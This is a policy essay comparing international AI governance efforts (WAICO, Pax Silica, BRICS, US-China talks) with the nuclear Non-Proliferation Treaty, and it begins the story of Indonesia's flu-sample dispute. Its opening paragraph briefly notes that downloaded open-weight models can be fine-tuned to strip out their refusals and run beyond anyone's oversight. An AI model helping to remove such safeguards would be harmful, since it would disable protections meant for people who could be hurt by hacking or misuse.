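Many American precautions work by controlling access to models. Anthropic can refuse a hacking request or close an account, and the Commerce Department can order a model offline. These controls don't work on a model that someone has downloaded. The user can train it further to remove its refusals, and nobody else sees what it does. A staged release like Project Glasswing therefore protects banks only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model.

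If developing countries come to rely on Chinese models, China will have more influence over which capabilities spread, because Chinese companies and officials will decide whether to publish each new model. An American rule against releasing dangerous models would then achieve little unless China adopted a similar one. The United States would also have less power to make other governments follow safety rules, since a ministry with a capable model on its own servers would lose less if it were cut off from Claude.

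Washington would keep its influence over hardware. DeepSeek publishes its weights in standard formats that run on Nvidia chips, and a Malaysian company would probably need those chips, and therefore an American licence, to run the models at scale. A government that uses Chinese models on American chips depends on both countries for future supply.

Open weights also make some safety work easier. Kenyan experts without access to Mythos could download Kimi K3 and test it in Swahili without permission, if they could get enough chips to run it.

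## The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica

China offers developing countries an institution to join as well as free models. Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 38 had signed by November. The United States had launched its own grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Neither bars its members from joining the other, and Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks.

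### What the Shanghai agreement sets up

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to Fudan University. President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal that autumn at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. The United States skipped the leaders' session.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. The RCC, an association of communications authorities in post-Soviet states, reports in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting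 open-source software. The Kazakh news site Zakon.kz reports that the agreement covers civilian uses only.

According to the Chinese state broadcaster, WAICO's first priority is capacity-building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. WAICO will also match countries that have AI technology with countries that need it, and support the UN's work, including the Global Digital Compact. Members remain free to cooperate with anyone else, and the broadcaster said that joining would not place unnecessary limits on their own AI development.

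The voting rule is less clear. The broadcaster said that the agreement contains decision procedures but didn't describe them. It also said that members would respect sovereign equality, which suggests equal votes or decisions by consensus. Equal votes would give small members more formal power than they have in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded. China holds about 26% of the votes there and can block major decisions alone, because they need 75%.

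Funding matters as much as votes, because a member that pays most of the costs can shape the programme whatever the voting rule. If China pays for nearly everything, poor members will get what it chooses to fund. Neither the broadcaster nor the foreign ministry spokesman who discussed China's ratification in November mentioned a budget or a scale of contributions.

China was the first to ratify the agreement. Its legislature approved it on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Vesti, a Russian state news service, reported that the foreign ministry would notify China, which keeps the official copy and records who has joined. The Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it is uncertain whether WAICO legally existed by the end of November.

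### Whether WAICO is mostly display

Members have received few documented benefits. Some experts at a meeting a week after the signing called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than an offer of clear commitments, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues that does not name the speakers. They thought China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Anyone can download these models, whether or not their government has joined WAICO. China's planning ministry did publish an action plan at the July conference for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing power and security.

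*Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, notes that the West tends to see the organisation as a show and that no G7 or EU member has joined. Their absence is weak evidence for this view, since WAICO's stated purpose is to serve developing countries. The article argues that WAICO can influence how the world uses AI without formal authority. Technical standards are one likely route. If members write Chinese standards into their public procurement rules, Chinese companies will have an advantage over competitors for years.

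The experts also said that few African states had taken part, but Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts ten among the first 29 signatories, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed two weeks later. African states therefore make up at least 13 of the 38 signatories (34%), more than double their share at the New Delhi summit.

Beijing has answered the general charge by pointing to how quickly it ratified. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in November that AI governance depends on action, that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it, and that China had ratified within four months because cooperation could not wait. According to the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called ratification a sign of "sincere" intentions and promised practical cooperation for the Global South. Quick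 ratification is good evidence that China wants WAICO to exist, but it gives little indication of how many engineers the organisation will train or how much computing power it will share.

Two scholars at China Agricultural University proposed a more useful test in *AI治理，全球南方国家需要的是什么* (2026), an article for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They argue that developing countries need reliable local data, officials who can assess an AI system, trained staff and a part in writing the rules. A farming system trained on data from large farms, for example, may serve smallholders badly. They say delivering equipment alone does not meet these needs, and they want projects to leave behind people who can maintain and adapt what was delivered. WAICO could publish results against that standard within a few years.

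### What Pax Silica offers

The US State Department runs Pax Silica to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its non-binding declaration encourages signatories to work together on the layers of the technology supply chain, which it calls "strategic stacks".

Ten partners joined at the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. They were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than a dozen affiliate countries took part. A larger group, the United States and 34 other countries, also signed a statement favouring AI policies that promote growth.

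The money comes from the Pax Fund, which Washington created by redirecting part of its 2022 programme of support for the chip industry. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each. The total will be at most $150 million, less than a third of what Malaysia planned to spend on its national AI project. The money will pay for a digital platform that certifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speeds them through customs. A pilot will begin with Panama's ports and customs service, and other members may follow.

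Such a platform could help a port win business and would presumably help American officials trace chips that end up in China, but it does not give Panama any chips. Several experts at the July meeting doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer, because it had no public roadmap and little money for its ambitions.

Signatories have not gained secure access to American AI either. The June order that cut off Fable 5 applied to them too, and many were still asking for reassurance in July. In November, Washington put Singapore, one of the first signatories, on its new list of countries that need licences for advanced chips.

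The governments that got large numbers of chips negotiated for them separately. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Washington approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates had accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI over ten years. They signed the Pax Silica declaration two months after the approval.

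The Chinese analysts use this case to argue that Washington is making itself the gatekeeper of the world's computing power. Their other main evidence is a leaked draft rule that would have required foreign buyers of more than 200,000 top chips to obtain security guarantees from their government and matching investment in American AI. The US government withdrew the draft in March 2026, and one official told Axios that it did not reflect Trump's policy. The draft is therefore weak evidence of what Washington will do, but it shows that some officials wanted to extend the Emirati bargain to other countries. Few developing countries could afford those terms.

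In the same month, the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. This programme is separate from Pax Silica and may matter more to a ministry that wants a working system. The buyer would depend on American suppliers for every layer of the system.

### Who joined which

Together, the reports and notices that list signatories of the Shanghai agreement name 24 of the 38. They include Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* (2026) and, for the later signatures, Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Reuters' regional count implies that eight of the 14 unnamed signatories are African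 and five are Asian.

The table sorts selected developing countries by membership and by when, if ever, their buyers first needed an American licence for advanced AI chips. It uses "developing" in the political sense, so it includes high-income states such as Brunei, Chile, Qatar and Singapore. The first licence column is based on the country groups in the US export rules of October 2023.

| Named as a signatory of | Licence since October 2023 | Licence since November 2026 | No licence for the whole country |
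|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO only | Cuba, Georgia, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Sudan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam | Brazil, Indonesia | Algeria, Brunei, Dominica, South Africa, Tanzania, Togo |
| Both | Kazakhstan | – | – |
| Pax Silica only | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Singapore | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Panama |
| Neither | Haiti | Malaysia, Thailand | Colombia, Mexico, Peru |

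Malaysia or Thailand could still be among the unnamed Asian signatories. Whichever countries those are, the largest group is the one in the last row. The two groupings have about 60 member states between them, so more than 130 of the UN's 193 members, including some 40 in Africa, have joined neither.

Countries that need American licences are over-represented in WAICO. Excluding China, 16 of the 23 named signatories need one (the 14 in the table, plus Russia and Belarus). Even if none of the 14 unnamed signatories needed one, the share would be 43%, compared with about 23% of all countries.

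This pattern does not show that the controls drove these countries to join the Chinese organisation. Washington put many of them on its list because of arms embargoes or close ties to Russia and China, and the same ties make them likely to join. Brazil and Indonesia signed four months before they needed licences, so the November rule cannot explain their decision. Washington was probably not punishing countries for signing either, since South Africa and Algeria signed and stayed off the list, while Singapore went on it despite belonging to Pax Silica.

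Their stated reasons for joining WAICO are mostly practical. Kazakhstan's government wanted a forum for sharing good practice and hoped to narrow the technology gap. Russia has its own language models, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that membership would help to promote Russian products in foreign markets. He also called for transparent rules on technologies that operate across borders, which comes closer to a grievance.

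The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica require too little of their members to be called rival blocs. Governments could sign the Shanghai agreement without giving up American products, or the Washington declaration without giving up Chinese ones. A government with no grievance could have joined either.

There is little evidence that states use membership in both groups to bargain. Kazakhstan is the only state named as a member of both, and nobody has reported that it won better terms from either side by joining the other. Its best bargaining asset is probably its minerals, which both China and the United States want. Pax Silica's members, however, have used their membership to ask for secure access to American models, an example of what Hirschman called "voice", though by November they had no guarantee of it.

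### Contested multilateralism

The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described this kind of institutional competition in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). The term refers to states or other actors using one multilateral institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. Challengers can take a dispute to a different existing body, which Morse and Keohane call regime shifting, or found a new one, which they call competitive regime creation.

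Their definition has three conditions. An institution with established rules and practices already governs the subject. Dissatisfied actors, whether or not they are members, move their efforts to another institution. The second institution's rules and practices then conflict with those of the first or change them significantly.

One of their examples is the International Renewable Energy Agency. Germany, Denmark and Spain promoted it in the 2000s because they thought the older International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. Germany helped found the new agency without leaving the older one, which later did much more work on renewables. Creating a rival institution can therefore be a way to reform the original, and the challengers can be rich countries.

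WAICO looks like competitive regime creation but does not yet fit the definition well. AI has no central institution whose rules WAICO could challenge. The nearest candidates are the network of safety institutes and the G7's code, which most WAICO members were never asked to join. American chip controls bind many members, but these are national law, not an international institution's rules. WAICO's founders also promise to support the UN. Whether WAICO meets the third condition depends on what it does. If it adopts methods for testing AI systems that differ from the safety network's, a developer in Indonesia might have to choose between them.

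Pax Silica could meet the third condition sooner. World Trade Organization rules generally require a member to apply its customs formalities equally to goods from all other members. A platform that speeds up shipments only for Pax Silica signatories might conflict with this requirement, depending on how Panama runs it. The challenger would then be the United States, which is certainly not complaining of exclusion.

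Competition may still help outsiders, because a small state can compare offers if both powers want members. This requires substantial offers, but by late 2026 one side had a port pilot and the other a plan for cooperation.

### BRICS, with members on both sides

BRICS began as a grouping of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since added other large emerging economies. Its leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They called for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance, respect for each state's right to regulate under its own laws, and more access and capacity-building for developing countries. The statement is not legally binding and sets up no fund. It came about three weeks before Li proposed WAICO, so it cannot count as an endorsement.

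India hosted the next summit, and the New Delhi declaration of September 2026 is, like other BRICS declarations, a political text that members cannot enforce against one another. (It is a different document from the New Delhi Declaration of the AI summit in February.)

Among BRICS members, Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa signed the Shanghai agreement, while India and the United Arab Emirates signed the Pax Silica declaration instead. BRICS works by consensus, so India can keep the bloc from adopting WAICO as its own institution. It has reason to do so because it also wants to speak for the Global South. The members' commercial interests differ as well. China and Russia want to sell AI abroad, while the Emirates need American chips for the data centres they are building.

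All the members can agree on a central role for the UN, which requires no money from them and leaves every government free to regulate as it likes. They would find it much harder to agree on who should pay for a poorer member's computing power.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi criticised restrictions on exports of advanced chips. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be one country's solitary undertaking but a "symphony" of international cooperation. Ten weeks later he agreed to a bilateral dialogue.

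After Trump and Xi met in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its 26 September statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

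Developing countries have reason to want these talks, because an accident involving an American or Chinese model could hurt people anywhere. A channel for incidents can work with two members, and adding 100 more would probably slow it down. The experts at the July meeting expected little of substance from the UN General Assembly unless the two powers first cooperated on particular problems, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models and reporting risks to the financial system.

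The first of those subjects also shows why other countries worry. If Washington and Beijing agreed that their companies should stop publishing the weights of their most capable models, that might be a sensible precaution against hacking, but it would also end the supply of new free models on which developers in Uganda, Malaysia and Singapore have built their own. None of the three governments would have a vote. As members of WAICO or Pax Silica they could raise objections there, but neither grouping gives its members a right to take part in the bilateral talks.

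Some of the experts feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would make AI governance look like a contest between two sides. A government in neither group may then get attention for its questions about language, electricity or fraud only when they help one side against the other. It can still raise them at the UN's dialogue in New York in May 2027, which China and the United States may attend.

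## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: an unequal bargain that lasted

In the 1960s the two leading powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote rules on nuclear weapons for everyone else. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, surprised them both. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the test led them to work together on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty openly divides its members into five states that may keep nuclear weapons and 186 that may not. Developing countries have complained about this division since the negotiations, but in the 56 years since the treaty took effect only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

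### The bargain and India's objection

The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualified. The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, sets out what each side owes the other:

- Under Articles I and II, the five may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone, and the other members may not build or acquire them.
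- Under Article III, the other members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
- Article IV gives every member a right to peaceful nuclear energy and asks those with the technology to help the rest, especially developing areas.
- Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

A member may withdraw under Article X on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

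*The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, distinguishes the treaty's strategic core from the promises that negotiators added in Articles IV and VI. The core is mutual restraint. For example, Argentina can more easily do without a bomb if Brazil has none either. Most members stay in the treaty for this core, although most complaints at its conferences are about the added promises. According to the journal article *Is the NPT unraveling?*, the disarmament promise was meant to keep states without nuclear weapons in the treaty, because few people in the 1960s expected them to renounce the bomb indefinitely while five states kept it.

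India took part in the negotiations and wanted a treaty that would also restrict the five nuclear powers' arsenals. The final text did not, and India refused to sign. It objected that only the states without weapons had to accept inspections and that Article VI set no deadline for disarmament. The cut-off date also favoured China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, because China had tested a weapon in time and India had not. In 1998, the year he became India's foreign minister, Jaswant Singh published an essay titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

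Unlike most states left out of AI rule-making, India had a say in the treaty talks, but it lost the argument and refused to join. Its fear of China might have kept it out of a fairer treaty too, so its refusal is only partial evidence that unequal terms drive states away.

### Who joined, who cheated and who gave up

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them when he spoke, and nine have them now.

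| Outcome | States | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Never joined | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan | The first three built nuclear weapons. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 |
| Announced withdrawal | North Korea | Left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006 |
| Caught in secret nuclear work as members | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria | Iran denies that it wanted a weapon |
| Gave up weapons, then joined | Belarus, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Ukraine | South Africa dismantled its own bombs. The others sent Soviet weapons to Russia |
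| Gave up programmes or weapons research | Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Korea, Sweden, among others | Libya stopped in 2003, the others earlier |

More than 20 states have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970. Of these, SWP counts only India, Pakistan and North Korea as having them today. Most experts think Israel built its first weapons before 1970. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said his country is the only one to have developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026).

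Iraq came closest to building a bomb while a member of the treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Some experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The IAEA had mainly been checking the sites and material that Iraq declared. It then began looking for undeclared ones too, and in 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol giving inspectors wider powers. At least 133 countries have concluded one. States that already resented inspections, which the five nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept, therefore agreed to more of them.

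### Whether the treaty restrained its members

The treaty's many compliant members may be weak evidence that it works. Sceptics argue that it only screens states, attracting those that never wanted a bomb. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested this claim in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they listed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

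CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains how the analysis accounted for self-selection. The analysis estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its characteristics. It then matched country-years (one country in one year) that were very similar except that one country had joined and the other had not, and compared them to estimate the effect of membership itself. The estimated probability that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

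The strongest reason to doubt the result is that the model cannot observe whether a government secretly wants a bomb. If countries that did not want one were more likely to join, the estimate of the treaty's effect would be too high. Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so a few changes to the data could alter the result. There are also few non-members to compare with members, since nearly every state eventually joined.

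Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, though not proof of causation. It also describes a case that the sceptics overlook, in which a government with nuclear ambitions regrets that its predecessor signed the treaty. The treaty may still restrain such a government, even though it would not sign today, because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans and invite sanctions or an attack.

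Neither the study nor its critics measure resentment. The figures suggest that members mostly obeyed, and many of them obeyed while complaining.

### The suppliers' groups and the waiver for India

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A committee of supplier states published its first list of restricted exports that September, and in 1975 seven suppliers began meeting in London to agree on stricter rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus and was not created by a treaty.

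Many developing countries saw the group as a cartel that took back part of what Article IV had promised. They had signed the treaty and tested no nuclear device, but now faced tighter controls because of what a non-member had done. Malaysia's government could make a similar complaint about the American chip rule of November 2026, which responded largely to the conduct of companies. Members regularly complained about the nuclear suppliers at the treaty's conferences, but none left over it.

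In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to stop supplying any state outside the five recognized nuclear powers that did not accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. This shut India out of most civilian nuclear trade. India tested weapons again in 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions, most of which it lifted within three years.

In September 2008, the United States urged the suppliers to exempt India from their 1992 rule, and they agreed. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt on testing. It gained access to foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and still refusing to join the treaty. Members such as Egypt had given up the option of building weapons to get the same access.

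The waiver probably rewarded staying outside the treaty more than any speech about discrimination had. Washington wanted India as a partner against China, and reactor companies wanted to sell there. Pakistan, which also had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty, asked for the same treatment and was refused. India's bargaining power therefore explains the exemption better than its grievance does, which fits what happened after its earlier disputes over supercomputers and rocket engines.

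### What members got for extending the treaty

The treaty was to last 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it. This gave the non-nuclear states leverage, because together they could have let it lapse or demanded another fixed term. In May 1995 the members agreed without a vote to extend it indefinitely.

In return, the nuclear powers supported a package in which members promised to finish a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, negotiate a ban on producing material for bombs, and make steady efforts to cut arsenals. A resolution called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states wanted because Israel was outside the treaty.

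Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never come into force. There is still no ban on bomb material. The conference on the Middle East zone that members had agreed to hold in 2012 did not take place. Arsenals did shrink, from about 70,000 warheads worldwide in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to a Swedish research institute's count cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the cuts came from agreements and decisions in Washington and Moscow. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

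In Hirschman's terms, the non-nuclear states gave up a collective threat of exit and kept only their voice. They can still refuse to endorse the declaration that members try to agree on at each review conference, usually held every five years, but this does the nuclear powers little harm.

### Three failed conferences

The last three review conferences all ended without an agreed document, the first three in a row to do so. Adoption required consensus, so any delegation could block the text. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked the 2015 text over the proposed conference on a Middle East zone, and Russia blocked the 2022 text over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

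In 2026, 130 states met for four weeks in New York. The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a short draft after only ten days and cut it repeatedly as delegations objected. The final version was eight pages long and omitted earlier references to North Korea's weapons. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused to be singled out and complained that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet withdrew the document on 22 May without putting it to a decision.

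Discontented developing countries therefore did not cause most of these failures. Two recognised nuclear powers blocked the first two texts, although the American objection in 2015 denied Arab states something they had wanted for twenty years. In 2026 many non-nuclear states were ready to accept a text that, according to SWP, recorded the erosion of earlier commitments. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes all three failures to regional disputes and argues that review conferences should not focus on those disputes.

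Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". SWP disagrees, noting that delegations used their closing statements to stress the treaty's value. The failures do seem to have lowered the treaty's standing (its legitimacy in Buchanan and Keohane's sociological sense), but nobody has shown that they led a state to build nuclear weapons.

### The prohibition treaty of 2017

Some members responded to slow disarmament by writing a treaty of their own. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, test, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let anyone station them on their territory. States adopted it at the United Nations in July 2017, and it came into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

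The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 73 parties in February 2025, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. When its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). It gained only two parties in almost two years of unusually high nuclear tension, and about three-fifths of the world's states are still not parties.

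The prohibition treaty fits Morse and Keohane's definition of contested multilateralism better than China's new AI organisation does, because its rules conflict with those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and lets their allies host them. The prohibition treaty's supporters reject the idea that it is a rival, and delegates at its 2026 review conference said that it complements the older treaty, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. One of the speakers was Viet, who had chaired the older treaty's failed conference in May.

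No party to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They created the new treaty to put pressure on the nuclear powers while keeping the older treaty's inspections, which let them monitor their neighbours' nuclear activities. The new treaty has not led to the removal of any warheads so far, but it gives its parties a forum in which no nuclear power can block a decision. A South African ambassador presided over the treaty's 2026 conference.

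### Iran's threat to leave

Iran has the strongest grievance of any current member. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026. During the war, Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the treaty. Ebrahim Rezaei, a parliamentary spokesman, said membership had "brought us no benefit" and had not protected the country's facilities (Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). Iran has itself given cause for suspicion by enriching uranium to near weapons grade and keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026).

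In September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, and Iranian lawmakers submitted another bill to withdraw from the NPT. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from an outlet close to Iran's ally Hezbollah, gives the vote as 23 in favour, with Russia, China and Niger against. On 15 November Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from Iranian state media, still described withdrawal as a demand, not a decision. Iran's complaint is about military attack, a far stronger motive for leaving than exclusion from a committee, yet it had not left by then.

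### What held the treaty together besides consent

The treaty has no enforcement machinery of its own, so its survival depended on other things, probably American alliances most of all. A country under the American "nuclear umbrella" gets much of the protection that its own bomb would give, without the cost. In the 1970s Washington also used South Korea's dependence on the alliance to stop its weapons programme.

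SWP finds that the countries now debating nuclear weapons are mainly American allies such as Poland, Germany and South Korea, which doubt that Washington would defend them. None is known to have decided to build a bomb. Other states complain louder about the treaty's inequality. If the treaty collapses, fear of being left undefended is therefore a more likely cause than resentment of that inequality.

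Inspections made cheating riskier, and the material for a bomb was hard to get. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires large, expensive plants. Supplier controls slowed the purchase of equipment, and inspectors had a physical substance to track. Governments that caught a country cheating could impose sanctions, as they did on Iran, or bomb the facility, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

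The two superpowers also restrained their own allies and tolerated each other's privileges, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call collusion. CSIS points out that this cannot be the whole explanation, because China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War ended. The journal article *Durable institution under fire?* warns that the treaty may do worse now that several powers compete, after doing well under two superpowers and then under one.

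### Which of these AI has and lacks

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology because both need a scarce physical input. Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training a model to enriching uranium, since governments could regulate the inputs to both. Chips may even be easier to control in one way, because so few companies can make the best ones.

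The comparison weakens once a developer has finished training. People who knew how to design a bomb have often been unable to build one because they lacked the fissile material, but a model's published weights are a finished product that anyone can download. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes this risk as having no direct nuclear parallel, and adds that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. A regime that controls chips could therefore slow the training of new models but would do little about those already published.

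AI also has no international inspectorate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the treaty and the IAEA as one of the strongest precedents for creating one. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds similarities, such as the need to count dual-use equipment across a whole country without exposing secrets. Baker also expected states to accept less intrusion for AI because they considered it a low priority at the time. Governments worry more about AI now than in 2023, so this is probably less of an obstacle.

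A harder obstacle is that AI inspections would have to begin with the United States and China, where most of the computing power is. They would need the consent of both governments, which are the two best able to refuse. The IAEA mostly inspects states without nuclear weapons, which had little choice but to accept. An AI regime would be fairer to developing countries than the nuclear one, since a country like Rwanda has almost nothing to inspect.

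AI also has no equivalent of the nuclear umbrella. The closest thing would be guaranteed access to frontier models for countries that agreed not to build their own, but the American order of June 2026 cut off allies along with everyone else. No AI agreement contains a right like the one in Article IV, although the nuclear record suggests that such a right would need more than good intentions to be effective.

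Washington does have sanctions, but they punish breaches of American law, which other countries never agreed to obey. Sanctions on Iran could at least be justified by a treaty that Iran had signed.

The largest difference between the treaty and a similar agreement on AI would be in what countries give up. Giving up the bomb makes a country safer if its neighbours do the same. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose a tool useful to its hospitals and tax offices, even if its neighbours gave it up too. An agreement covering only the most dangerous capabilities, such as attacking power grids, would be more like the nuclear bargain, because every government gains if its rivals lack them.

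AI governance also has less time than nuclear governance did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. The IAEA approved its stronger inspection protocol 27 years after the treaty took effect, while Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months.

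## Indonesia's refusal to share flu viruses, 2007 to 2011

States without nuclear weapons gave up their main bargaining tool in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. In 2006 Indonesia realised that it had a bargaining tool of its own, because rich countries urgently needed its samples of a deadly bird flu virus. It stopped sending them to the World Health Organization (WHO) that December, and the dispute became public early the next year. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system under which companies that use flu samples give something in return.

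### Free samples and expensive vaccines

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For over 50 years, national laboratories had sent samples for free to a WHO network. A few specialised centres identified the strains and passed their findings, and sometimes the viruses, to manufacturers. No treaty governed the arrangement. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007), a WHO official called it a "north-north process" because the buyers of flu vaccine were in industrialised countries. According to *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, a study of the negotiations, nine of these countries had most of the manufacturing capacity in 2006.

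The H5N1 strain of bird flu made poorer countries important suppliers of samples. It seldom infected people, but scientists feared it would begin to spread easily among them. From July 2005 to December 2007, Indonesia reported 116 human cases, the most in the world, and 81% of the patients died (Hong, *Viral Sovereignty*, 2018).

Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu in 2005 and found that countries with no human cases had bought up the supply. The next year, a journalist told her that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had sent to WHO. Elbe, a professor of international relations, recounts in *Haggling over viruses* that Indonesia accused WHO of breaking its own guidelines, which required the country's consent before samples left WHO's network. Companies then offered Indonesia vaccines at commercial prices,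 which the government said it could not afford for 220 million people.

Indonesia also complained about scientists presenting analyses of its viruses at international meetings without permission, and about patents. WHO acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of samples from the network without the consent of the countries that supplied them.

### The refusal and the risk

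In February 2007 WHO offered Indonesia a better laboratory and as much vaccine as it needed. Supari refused because she wanted countries that supplied samples to have a right to the benefits, rather than depend on charity. Few governments in disputes over technology have given up so much for a grievance. India, for example, kept buying American computers while complaining about American controls.

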